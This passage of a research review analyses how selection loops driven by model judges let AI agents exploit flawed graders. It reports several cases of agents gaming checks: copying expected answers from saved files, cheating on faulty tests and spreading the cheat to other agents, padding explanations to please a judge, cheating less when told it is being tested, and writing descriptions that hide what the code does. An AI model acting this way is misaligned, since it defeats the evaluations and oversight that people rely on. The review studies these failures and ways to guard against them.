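and retired it if the score was −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45 percent or less. Patience turned out to be important. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, describe a harsher version that retired skills after 20 uses if they had succeeded half the time or less. The library shrank to two skills and the gains disappeared. A skill that really succeeds 60 percent of the time has about a 24 percent chance of failing the 20-use test the first time it is applied, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of failing the 100-use test.

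The group also proved that a library with such a rule can't make an agent perform much worse than it would with no skills, if the score is an unbiased measure of how much each skill helps. This assumption is doubtful even with perfect tests, because the score measures how often the agent succeeds with the skill, without subtracting how often it would have succeeded anyway. A skill that raised success on hard problems from 26 to 40 percent would be useful, but the rule would retire it.

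With a model judge, the assumption fails in a more damaging way. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Curator*, found that random errors in both directions leave retirement working, but that false passes switch it off beyond a sharp threshold. Let s be a skill's true success rate and f the share of its failures that the judge passes. If the judge recognises all the successes, the skill appears to succeed at the rate

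s + (1 − s)f

A skill that actually succeeds 20 percent of the time appears to succeed 60 percent of the time if the judge passes half of its failures, so a 50 percent cut-off will leave it in place. More data doesn't help, because the observed rate converges to 60 percent. The cut-off removes the skill reliably only if the judge passes fewer than 37.5 percent of the skill's failures. The table gives the corresponding limits for other skills and for the 45 percent cut-off in Ratchet.

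| True success rate | Highest tolerable false-pass rate, 50% cut-off | Highest tolerable false-pass rate, 45% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 45% |
| 10% | 44% | 39% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 31% |
| 30% | 29% | 21% |
| 40% | 17% | 8% |

Random error has much less effect. If the judge reverses a quarter of its passes and a quarter of its failures, the skill that succeeds 20 percent of the time appears to succeed 35 percent of the time, which is still below both cut-offs. The judge would have to reverse about 42 percent of its verdicts for the skill to survive the 45 percent cut-off.

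This simple calculation agrees with the main findings of *The Blind Curator*, but the paper's results suggest a worse outlook for judges in practice. *The Blind Curator* added artificial errors to automatic scores on report-writing and programming tasks, and found that retirement kept working only when false passes were close to zero. This is probably because many bad skills are only moderately bad. As the table shows, a judge that passes 10 percent of failures keeps a skill with a 40 percent success rate above the 45 percent cut-off. Real judges often pass a larger share of failures, as all of Wang's did on school mathematics even before any training against them.

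Low cut-offs are especially vulnerable to a judge's errors. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes a system that removes a skill if its success rate falls below 5 percent. If a model judge decided what counted as success, a skill that never worked would survive as long as the judge wrongly passed at least 5 percent of its attempts.

In *The Blind Curator*, the harm was hard to see because average quality fell only when the false passes also hid the failures that the system needed for writing new skills. Otherwise quality held steady, and someone watching the average wouldn't have known that retirement had stopped. The researchers suggest planting known defects in some outputs before deployment and counting how many the judge passes. This takes little work, but it measures the false-pass rate only for the kinds of defects planted, and selection may favor other kinds.

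A culling loop that removes the bottom half is less vulnerable to a lenient judge than one with a fixed cut-off. Suppose the judge passes half of all failures, whichever agent produces them. Agents with true success rates of 20 and 80 percent then appear to succeed 60 and 90 percent of the time. The gap between them halves, so luck affects the ranking more, but the worse agent still tends to rank lower and be removed.

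The ranking reverses only if some agents' failures pass more often than others'. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time, but hides its failures well enough that 80 percent of them pass, appears to succeed 84 percent of the time, while an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time and has 10 percent of its failures pass appears to succeed 82 percent. Culling would then favour the worse agent and any heritable trait that hides its failures.

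### Whether a judge can recognise a better skill

Many systems use a gate, which accepts a rewritten skill only if it scores higher than the old one. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked when a model judge could control such a gate without seeing the correct answers. They treated grading as a hidden attempt to solve the problem, in which the judge works out its own answer and passes a candidate's answer if the two match.

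Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c. It then passes a right answer with probability c. It passes a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly and are independent of the candidate's. The judge's discrimination between right and wrong answers, with ties counting as half, is therefore

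½(1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

With four possible answers, a judge that is right 70 percent of the time passes 70 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, for a discrimination of 0.8. A judge that is right 25 percent of the time passes right and wrong answers equally often, so it is useless as a filter. In general, the judge's accuracy, c, must be greater than 1/k, where k is the number of possible answers.

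This condition isn't enough, because the judge and candidate may make the same mistakes. If the judge is right 40 percent of the time but agrees with half of the candidate's wrong answers, its discrimination is 0.45, slightly worse than a coin toss. Shared mistakes are likely in populations of agents built on the judge's own model.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by recording a judge's scores during real optimization runs in which correct answers controlled the gate. The scores were no better than chance on research mathematics, where the judge could hardly solve the problems, but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. When judges controlled the gate instead, those that failed the competence test accepted rewrites that made the skill worse. One judge that passed accepted no harmful rewrites and erred only by rejecting good ones.

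The theory covers questions with one right answer. Many tasks are easier to check than to do, so a judge could verify that a market report's sources exist without being able to write the report. A judge can also misgrade a problem that it can solve, as Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 judge did. A good score on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a judge will select well, and Chen and colleagues found that such scores tend to overstate the competence that matters.

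A judge may be better at assessing finished skills than individual changes. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared six ways of producing skills on six sets of tasks. A model judge read the finished skills and rated each on five questions, such as whether it described a reusable procedure. In 108 of 126 pairs of skills (86 percent), the higher-rated skill also did better on new tasks.

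The judges in Zeng and colleagues' study did no better than chance at picking the better of two skills, but they read records of agents using the skills, while Piao and colleagues' judge read the skills themselves. Its questions closely match the faults the researchers had found by reading overfitted skills. The 126 pairs reuse a much smaller number of skills, so they aren't independent tests. Most importantly, the skills hadn't evolved under this judge. If a loop selected skills for high ratings, the 86 percent could fall.

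The same judge was poor at judging single edits. In one run, it called two edits harmful, but one of them raised success on new tasks by 10 percentage points. The other lowered it by 5. A loop makes many small changes, so it would rely on judgments of single edits.

Piao and colleagues' results also show that a gap between training and test scores can arise without a judge. Of the 21 skills that improved on their training tasks, 5 kept the whole improvement on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. The harmful edit took an instruction to create a summary file when one was required and changed it to create one every time. This helped on the training tasks because they happened to reward it. A hidden check for exploitation therefore has to cover the tasks the judge scored as well as new ones. If the judge's score and the hidden check agree on the old tasks and the improvement disappears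 only on new ones, the problem is overfitting.

### What rewriting changes without selection

A trait can spread through a population even if no judge rewards it, because the model that rewrites the candidates has its own biases. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They instructed six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve the text, thirty times in a row. The models received no scores, and each rewrite replaced the previous version even if it was worse.

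The skills became less useful. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 office, science and software tasks, agents' success rates fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2 to 71.4 percent, the same as with no skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7 to 78.7 percent, below the 81.1 percent the models achieved with no skill.

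To find out what rewriting had removed, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten versions of the skill from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version. They then divided the expert's text into items, such as a command or a rule. After thirty rewrites, 84.2 percent of the items that appeared in all ten of a model's own versions survived, compared with only 23.1 percent of those that appeared in none. Rewriting had mostly removed what only the expert knew, and when the researchers put those items back into the SkillsBench skills, the agents regained most of the lost success.

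Biologists call this kind of change mutation bias, to distinguish it from drift, in which traits become more or less common by luck. It belongs to the second term of the Price equation, the change during copying. Selection has to overcome it before a population can improve. In the market report example, the ten survivors stay in the population unaltered and each rewrite changes only a line or two, so the damage should be smaller than in these experiments.

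Mutation bias makes judge-exploiting traits harder to identify. If separate runs under a fixed judge all end with the same confident, generic prose, the cause could be the judge's bias or a shared rewriting model that would produce such prose under any judge. The two causes may also work together, because a judge trained on similar text may give high scores to what the rewriting model tends to write. To separate them, researchers can run the same loop with survivors chosen at random and attribute only the difference between the two sets of runs to selection.

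### Copying between agents

Candidates in a culling loop normally inherit traits from a parent, but agents that can see one another's work can also copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment.

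The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task that couldn't be done. An agent could therefore pass that test only by cheating, for instance by adding a line that returned the wrong answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

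Imitation had a larger effect. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The size of the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the study, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a cheat that had been accepted. Four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the other figures are for that one model.

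In the largest experiment, Vaid arranged 256 agents in a network where each could see six neighbours' previous submissions, with no label showing which had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted to always submit honest work. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30 percent three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent.

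Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest cheated 2 percent of the time. Copying may not explain the whole gap. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. The spread of cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second one.

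This kind of spread can be much faster than selection. In the earlier example, a sentence claiming careful revision needed about eight rounds of culling to reach half of a large population, whereas a single accepted cheat in a shared record can affect nearly every agent by the next round. But copied behaviour may disappear more easily. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time. Agents could pass the habit on through a long shared history but passed on little of it through a short set of notes.

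Nearly all these experiments used the visible tests as the evaluator, so they show how an exploit spreads but not which exploits a model judge would reward. In the one exception, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, far fewer than a judge prone to false passes would approve. The record nearly always labelled the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it there also cheated.

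In a culling loop, such a reviewer would also give those imitators low marks, so selection would work against them. But a deleted agent can still influence others if its work stays in a shared folder. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. An agent's own history can have a similar effect, since 72 of 84 agents repeated an accepted cheat when told it came from their own earlier attempt. Offspring that can read their parents' winning reports may therefore inherit an exploit that isn't in their instructions.

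### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

Some researchers argue that the method of selection affects how much exploitation it produces. Evolution strategies are a way of training a model's weights that resembles evolution more closely than GRPO does. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, each step makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to every weight in each copy. After scoring the copies, the method changes the original weights θ by

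θ(new) = θ + α · average(Zₙ · εₙ)

where εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Zₙ is how far that copy's score lies above or below the average in standard deviations, and α is the size of the step. The copies don't survive. The next step starts from a single model that has moved towards the better copies and away from the worse ones.

Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from one task, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a correct answer. Some GRPO runs learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. The runs with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without producing such strings, even though their training did not penalise divergence from the original model.

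They offer two explanations. GRPO samples each word at random, which gives a model many chances to find an exploit, while evolution strategies add randomness only once, to the weights. Evolution strategies also favour weights that still score well after small changes. An exploit that needs very precise weights would disappear from most of the noisy copies, so it would add little to their average score.

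A commenter on the forum post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* objected that one lucky copy could still dominate. If 29 copies score 1 and one scores 100, the high scorer has a z-score of about 5.4 and the others about −0.2 each, so the model moves mainly towards the exploit. Whether it reaches the exploit depends on the size of the noise. The commenter acknowledged that the method optimizes a smoothed version of the reward unless the noise is very small. They also thought that evolutionary methods in general hack rewards about as much as reinforcement learning does.

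Smoothing should protect against fragile exploits more than against robust ones, and many exploits of a model judge's biases are probably robust. If a judge overrates a confident tone, a model that writes confidently will probably still do so after small changes to its weights, as will most of the noisy copies. The experiment on short answers doesn't test this, because its reward came from a formula rather than a judge. A stronger penalty on divergence also stopped the exploit under GRPO, so smoothing's advantage over well-tuned reinforcement learning may be small.

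Later work makes the comparison look less certain. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same evolution strategy with another version of GRPO, using two smaller models and four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight combinations. The two papers disagree most on an arithmetic game called Countdown. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qiu and colleagues had found accuracies of 37.3 percent for evolution strategies and 14.8 percent for the better of two GRPO settings, while Abdi and colleagues found 53.0 and 56.4 percent. If the choice of GRPO program and settings can affect accuracy this much, it may also affect how often GRPO exploits a reward.

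Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged abilities the model already had. Accuracy on a test of common sense ended about 10 percent below its best level, and kept falling after performance on Countdown had stopped improving. Under GRPO, accuracy on the same test stayed stable. Evolution strategies also changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO did. Abdi and colleagues didn't test whether evolution strategies exploit rewards more. The conference version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* still claims that the method is less susceptible to reward hacking. A convincing test would train models with each method against the same frozen judge and use hidden answers to measure accuracy.

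The result wouldn't directly apply to culling prompts. Evolution strategies average many small changes into one model, whereas culling keeps whole agents. An agent whose instructions contain an exploit can survive unchanged, even if the exploit would fail with slightly different instructions.

### The experiment that nobody has run

The experiments on populations each lack something that an answer to the original question requires.

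| Experiment | Rounds | What decided which candidates survived | Check on real quality | Traits measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 | Model judge | None clearly independent | Length, on one set of tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, Ratchet | 100 | Automatic tests | 40 separate problems, which could also trigger a return to an earlier library | None |
| Piao and colleagues | Up to 20 | Results on training or validation tasks | New tasks | Examples of over-general rules |
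| Guo and colleagues | 30 | Nothing, since every rewrite replaced the last | Known answers and automatic tests | Share of the expert's items kept |
| Vaid | Up to 5 | Nothing, since there was no culling | Detection of forbidden code | Cheating |

Teng, Cai and An's shopping experiment came closer, but an audit after the search can't show when a trait appeared or how fast it spread. Loops in commercial use, such as those Wahi describes, have real judges but no control groups. In *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the scoring method evolves along with the skills, so the judge isn't fixed.

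The missing experiment would follow a population for many generations under a fixed judge, with a hidden check and a count of traits in every round. It needs a task, such as answering questions about company accounts, with known answers that the judge can't see. Before starting, the researchers would audit the judge and write down which traits they expected to spread. They would then run the same loop in three ways, selecting survivors by the judge's choices, by lottery or by the hidden answers. The lottery run would show what rewriting does by itself, and the hidden-answer run would show how much the agents could have improved.

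With twenty agents and thirty rounds, ten runs of each kind would produce 18,000 pieces of work. That is less than twice the number of answers in one of Wang's training runs. The researchers would record the judge's mark and the hidden result for each piece. If a trait spread faster under the judge than under the lottery, they could delete it from the final agents and mark their work again. If the judge's marks fell by more than the hidden results, the trait was exploiting the judge.

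Because luck matters so much among twenty agents, the researchers should repeat the experiment with 200 to see how much the outcome depends on population size. The agents would also have to work without seeing one another's reports, or copying could be mistaken for selection.

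## Reports from deployed systems and public leaderboards

Companies and researchers already run selection loops on real work, though without the lottery and hidden-answer runs of the missing experiment. Their reports show which exploits occur in practice and how people discover them. The reports don't reliably show how often selection goes wrong, because people are more likely to write about a loop that surprised them.

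### Prompts rewritten to please a judge

Wahi ran prompt-optimization loops on ten sets of test cases over several months of 2026. Nine sets contained legal and commercial documents, such as contracts that an agent had to check for violations, and the tenth contained software repositories. In each loop, an optimizer model rewrote a prompt, and the new version replaced the old one if it scored at least as well.

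In an optimization loop for checking contracts, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each violation with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain stock terms. Without any hint of this, the optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent.

Part of that rise may have come from correct explanations that the judge had previously failed. Wahi also describes an agent that flagged the right clause and gave a valid reason, but failed because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. If there were many such cases, 80.0 percent could be closer than 23.1 percent to the true share of correct explanations. The preamble would still be a judge-exploiting trait, since it raised the score without improving the work. The report doesn't give the number of correct explanations, so it's unclear how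 many of the new passes were false.

The percentages also come from very few cases. The sets that scored explanations separately had 9 to 19 cases each. At those sizes, 23.1 percent can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0 percent only 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Unless Wahi pooled several sets, the judge scored a different number of explanations before and after the change.

The software judge had a different weakness: it was lenient towards tidy code. It gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the program would eventually run out of memory and crash. A human expert gave it 1. Another program contained working login credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. Because the judge had identified the relevant code and rated it favourably, telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

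One of the worst failures came mostly from how a program handled missing ratings, rather than from the judge's opinions. An early prototype selected among versions of the judge's own prompt, scoring each version by how close its ratings of software came to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text that contained no ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 out of 5 was closer to the reference ratings than the working judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the prototype adopted the placeholder prompt.

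A default value had therefore become part of the scoring, although nobody had thought of it that way. Selection responds to everything that affects the final score, so an audit of the judge alone can miss an exploit like this.

Wrong reference labels can do similar damage. In one case, a data-processing fault labeled an agreement compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses, so an agent lost credit for correctly reporting that they were missing. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A judge that applied the label perfectly would have caused the same deletion.

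Agents in other runs had access to files, found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected text. These runs scored 100 percent on six sets of cases, while runs without file access scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent. The copying was exposed when the agents reported an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do but which one case required by mistake.

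### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi tried to make the judge of software more accurate by changing its prompt. The table shows the reported percentages converted back into numbers of repositories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches with the reference, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original prompt) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each mark | 24 | 0.69 |
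| 3 | Limits on marks for code that leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on marks for interface code that leaves connections open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the mark, instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

The last change kept the wording of the scoring guide but altered the order in which the judge writes its mark and its reasoning. If the judge gives its mark first, its reasoning can only justify that mark, so reasoning first may lead to a different one. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore advice but has to follow the required writing order.

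That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The reported gain of 9.3 percentage points is relative to round 5, the worst of the six. Compared with the original prompt, the new one matched the reference on only three more repositories, in a single run. The average error also improved, but the changes could easily rank differently if all six rounds were repeated.

The reference ratings are also doubtful. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39, so most of the test measured the judge's agreement with another model. The final prompt matched human ratings on 80 percent of the 15 repositories used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent of the reference ratings on the full set. If those 15 are part of the 54, it matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but some of it could come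 from a difference between the engineers' standards and the model's.

### Rules that a judge can't overrule

Wahi's solution was to let judges advise but have fixed rules make the final decision. The model that drafts a change can't apply it. Before any model reviews the draft, a program rejects it if it adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (the limit is higher when a prompt needs restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. A model called the Teacher then decides whether the change is sensible. If it approves, the loop applies the change, repeats the tests and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

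To detect overfitting, the loop also hides some cases from the drafting models when a set is large enough. Wahi checks for cheating by deliberately planting a case that no honest agent can pass, an idea that came from the accident with the full stop. A perfect score then triggers an investigation.

About fifty rounds under these rules produced 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Three were drafts that told the agent to use files or commands, and two were drafts with too many examples. The remaining two were the copied answer to the impossible case and the empty scoring guide. The empty guide shouldn't count as a success for the rules, because Wahi reports that the loop adopted it and a person caught it.

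The rules probably would not have stopped the preamble of stock terms. Such an edit can be short and breaks no mechanical rule. Because it raises the pass rate, the loop would not reverse it. Holding back some cases doesn't help if the same judge marks them. The remaining safeguard is the Teacher, which is itself a model judge. The optimizer gets up to three attempts to satisfy the Teacher and keeps a record of the objections to its earlier drafts. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may simply be better tailored to the Teacher.

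The same objection applies to the best evidence that the loops produced real improvement. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points (nine cases) on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points (two cases) on 19 held-out cases. A model judge marked both groups, so the similar gains could reflect better work or a trick that works equally well on new documents.

All of this comes from one author, one family of models and single runs on systems that nobody else can inspect. The catalogue of eleven kinds of failure lists what Wahi happened to notice, so it can't be used to estimate which kinds are common. It is useful for the mechanisms it describes, because several of them, like the default value of 3, are specific enough for other people to look for in their own loops.

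### Goblins and recursive manifolds

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much larger case of an ornament spreading. It reports that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1, and mentions of gremlins by 52 percent. Employees and users kept noticing the creatures in metaphors, and the habit grew over later releases.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional personality called Nerdy. During training, the models had earned a reward for playing this personality well. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins earned a higher reward than answers to the same problems that did not. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

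The habit spread beyond the personality that had been rewarded for it. Over training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI also found many of these words in the data used to train GPT-5.5. It thinks the habit spread partly because models' answers were reused as training data, which is a form of inheritance between generations of models. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did. It was already in training by the time OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data.

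OpenAI doesn't say whether a model judge gave the reward, so the goblins are evidence about flawed rewards in general. The comparison also doesn't show what the reward favoured, because OpenAI compared answers that already differed instead of adding a goblin to an answer and scoring it again. The reward may have favoured playful answers, which also happened to mention goblins more often. Either way, a meaningless habit became common in a very widely used product without anyone intending it. People noticed the goblins because they are conspicuous, but a tendency to leave out caveats could have spread in the same way and attracted far less attention.

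*My 104 AI Agents Started Producing Bullshit*, a story by the hobbyist Sunjun, describes a similar case in which the judge model is known. Sunjun reports running a society of agents whose work a small Gemma model scored from 0 to 2. Half of the work consisted of agents diagnosing or improving themselves. Claims about stabilizing a "recursive sentiment manifold" scored higher than a report of a fixed bug. High-scoring agents earned the right to teach their methods to others, and the nonsense spread.

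Sunjun then told the judge to give 0 to any claim without specific evidence, and to choose 0 when in doubt. Almost everything scored 0, which Sunjun took as a measure of how empty the work had been. But a judge with those instructions would also fail a lot of honest work, and it can't select anything if nearly every score is the same. The story illustrates the process well, but it adds almost no evidence that the process happens, because it has no independent measure of quality and no counts of how the phrases spread.

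### When mathematicians write the scoring function

Exploits also appear when the judge is an exact program. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. In each experiment, the user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. Language models then rewrite the program, sometimes producing tens of thousands of versions, but can't alter the scoring function.

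Evolved programs often exploited loopholes in the evaluator. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Another said runs that seemed to be going well often turned out to be cheating. Before each run, a model checked the experiment for known loopholes and was good at finding the common ones, but new exploits still emerged regularly during the runs.

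To catch loopholes, the mathematicians started with short runs and looked at pictures of the constructions instead of reading thousands of lines of code. When they found a loophole, they revised the scoring function to close it and started again. They changed the function only between runs. This approach seems to have worked, since the participants published several papers based on their results.

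Bäuerle and colleagues call exploitation a frequent failure but don't report how many of the 2,300 experiments it affected. They work at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The study suggests that replacing a model judge with code removes the effect of the model's preferences, but that someone still has to inspect the winners. Mathematicians are unusually well placed to do that because a picture of touching spheres can reveal a mistake at a glance, whereas checking a market report may take as long as writing one.

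### Leaderboards as selection among models

Public leaderboards also create selection, because a developer who builds several versions of a model may release the one that ranks highest and use it as the basis for the next. Whether this favours better models depends partly on who judges them.

On the chatbot leaderboard AlpacaEval, the judge is a version of GPT-4 that compares each chatbot's answers to 805 requests with a reference model's answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much length affected the judge's decisions. They moved a single model's win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 percent by instructing it to be more concise or more verbose.

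Their correction adjusted the judge's results without changing the judge. They fitted a formula that predicted the judge's choices from the quality of the two models, the difficulty of the request and the difference in answer length, then used it to calculate what the win rate would have been with answers of equal length. After the correction, the win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent under different instructions about verbosity. The ranking's correlation with people's votes on another leaderboard also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

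The experiment shows that developers could have climbed the original leaderboard by making their models wordier, but not how many did so. This kind of correction removes only the bias it was designed for. Researchers later found that even giving the same answer to every request could earn a high score on leaderboards with model judges.

On Chatbot Arena, human judges vote on pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many versions privately and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

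Private testing is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and it can raise a company's leaderboard score through luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have independent random errors, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. A company can also learn which style voters prefer and train its next model to use it. People's votes can therefore be exploited too, but this case is not evidence about the particular biases of AI judges.

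### Whether honest agents would solve the problem

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan released seemingly encouraging results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time.

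The test has 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The newest models don't all cheat less. Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both of which appeared within days of the GPT-6.2 models. The developer seems to matter at least as much as the date. Rates also vary with the test. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates for 13 models ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, to 13.9 percent. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July 2026 all five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity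 tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

A low cheating rate may also mean that a model can tell when it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent when the task included one extra sentence identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and the author calls it tentative. If the result holds more widely, rates from recognizable tests will understate how often such a model cheats elsewhere.

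Lower cheating rates might mean less exploitation of judges. *why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on tasks also tend to invent more plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a program that doesn't exist. A judge without access to the facts would pass such answers. But the correlation could have another cause, such as how much care a developer takes over both problems.

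An honest model can still have traits that exploit a judge. The agent that opened its explanations with stock terms was following its instructions, and the small models that learned to write fluent but wrong mathematics didn't tamper with anything. Neither would count as cheating in a test like Gray Swan's. Honest agents should make some exploits, such as copied answers, less common, but padding and misplaced confidence would remain.

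Even a low rate of cheating can matter in a loop that runs long enough. At 0.8 percent per run, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one of twenty agents cheated within thirty rounds. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to provide them, and a successful cheat wouldn't spread unless something passed it on. But it can spread quickly among agents that share their work, as it did in Vaid's experiments.

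A near miss in peralice's tests is closer to judge exploitation than any of these rates. Automatic graders had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, and peralice at first suspected the graders were faulty because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest. On closer inspection, some numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. A judge that read only the descriptions would probably have passed the solutions.

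## Tests of remedies: better judges, added checks and judges that change

A judge that reads only an agent's account of its work can miss faults it would find by doing the work itself. One remedy is to make the judge do the work, which changes how it perceives candidates. Other remedies make bad work harder to pass off as good, or let the judge change along with the candidates.

### A judge that answers first

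In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the kinds of answer it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

Accuracy was that low because the required answer format kept the model from reasoning at length. This left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing. When the model could reason freely, 84 percent of its answers were correct before training, and training produced a gap of only 0.09 between pass rate and accuracy.

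Since one model did both jobs, training might have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou tested this by giving the new wrong answers to the original judge. On a sample of 128 problems, the original judge passed 89 percent of these answers, compared with 65 percent of the wrong answers from before training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When the same training used correct answers as the reward, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's pass rate tracked accuracy.

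The new wrong answers also fooled other models. The table gives results on the full set of 1,319 problems from one training run.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before → after training | Advantage of right answers over wrong ones, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
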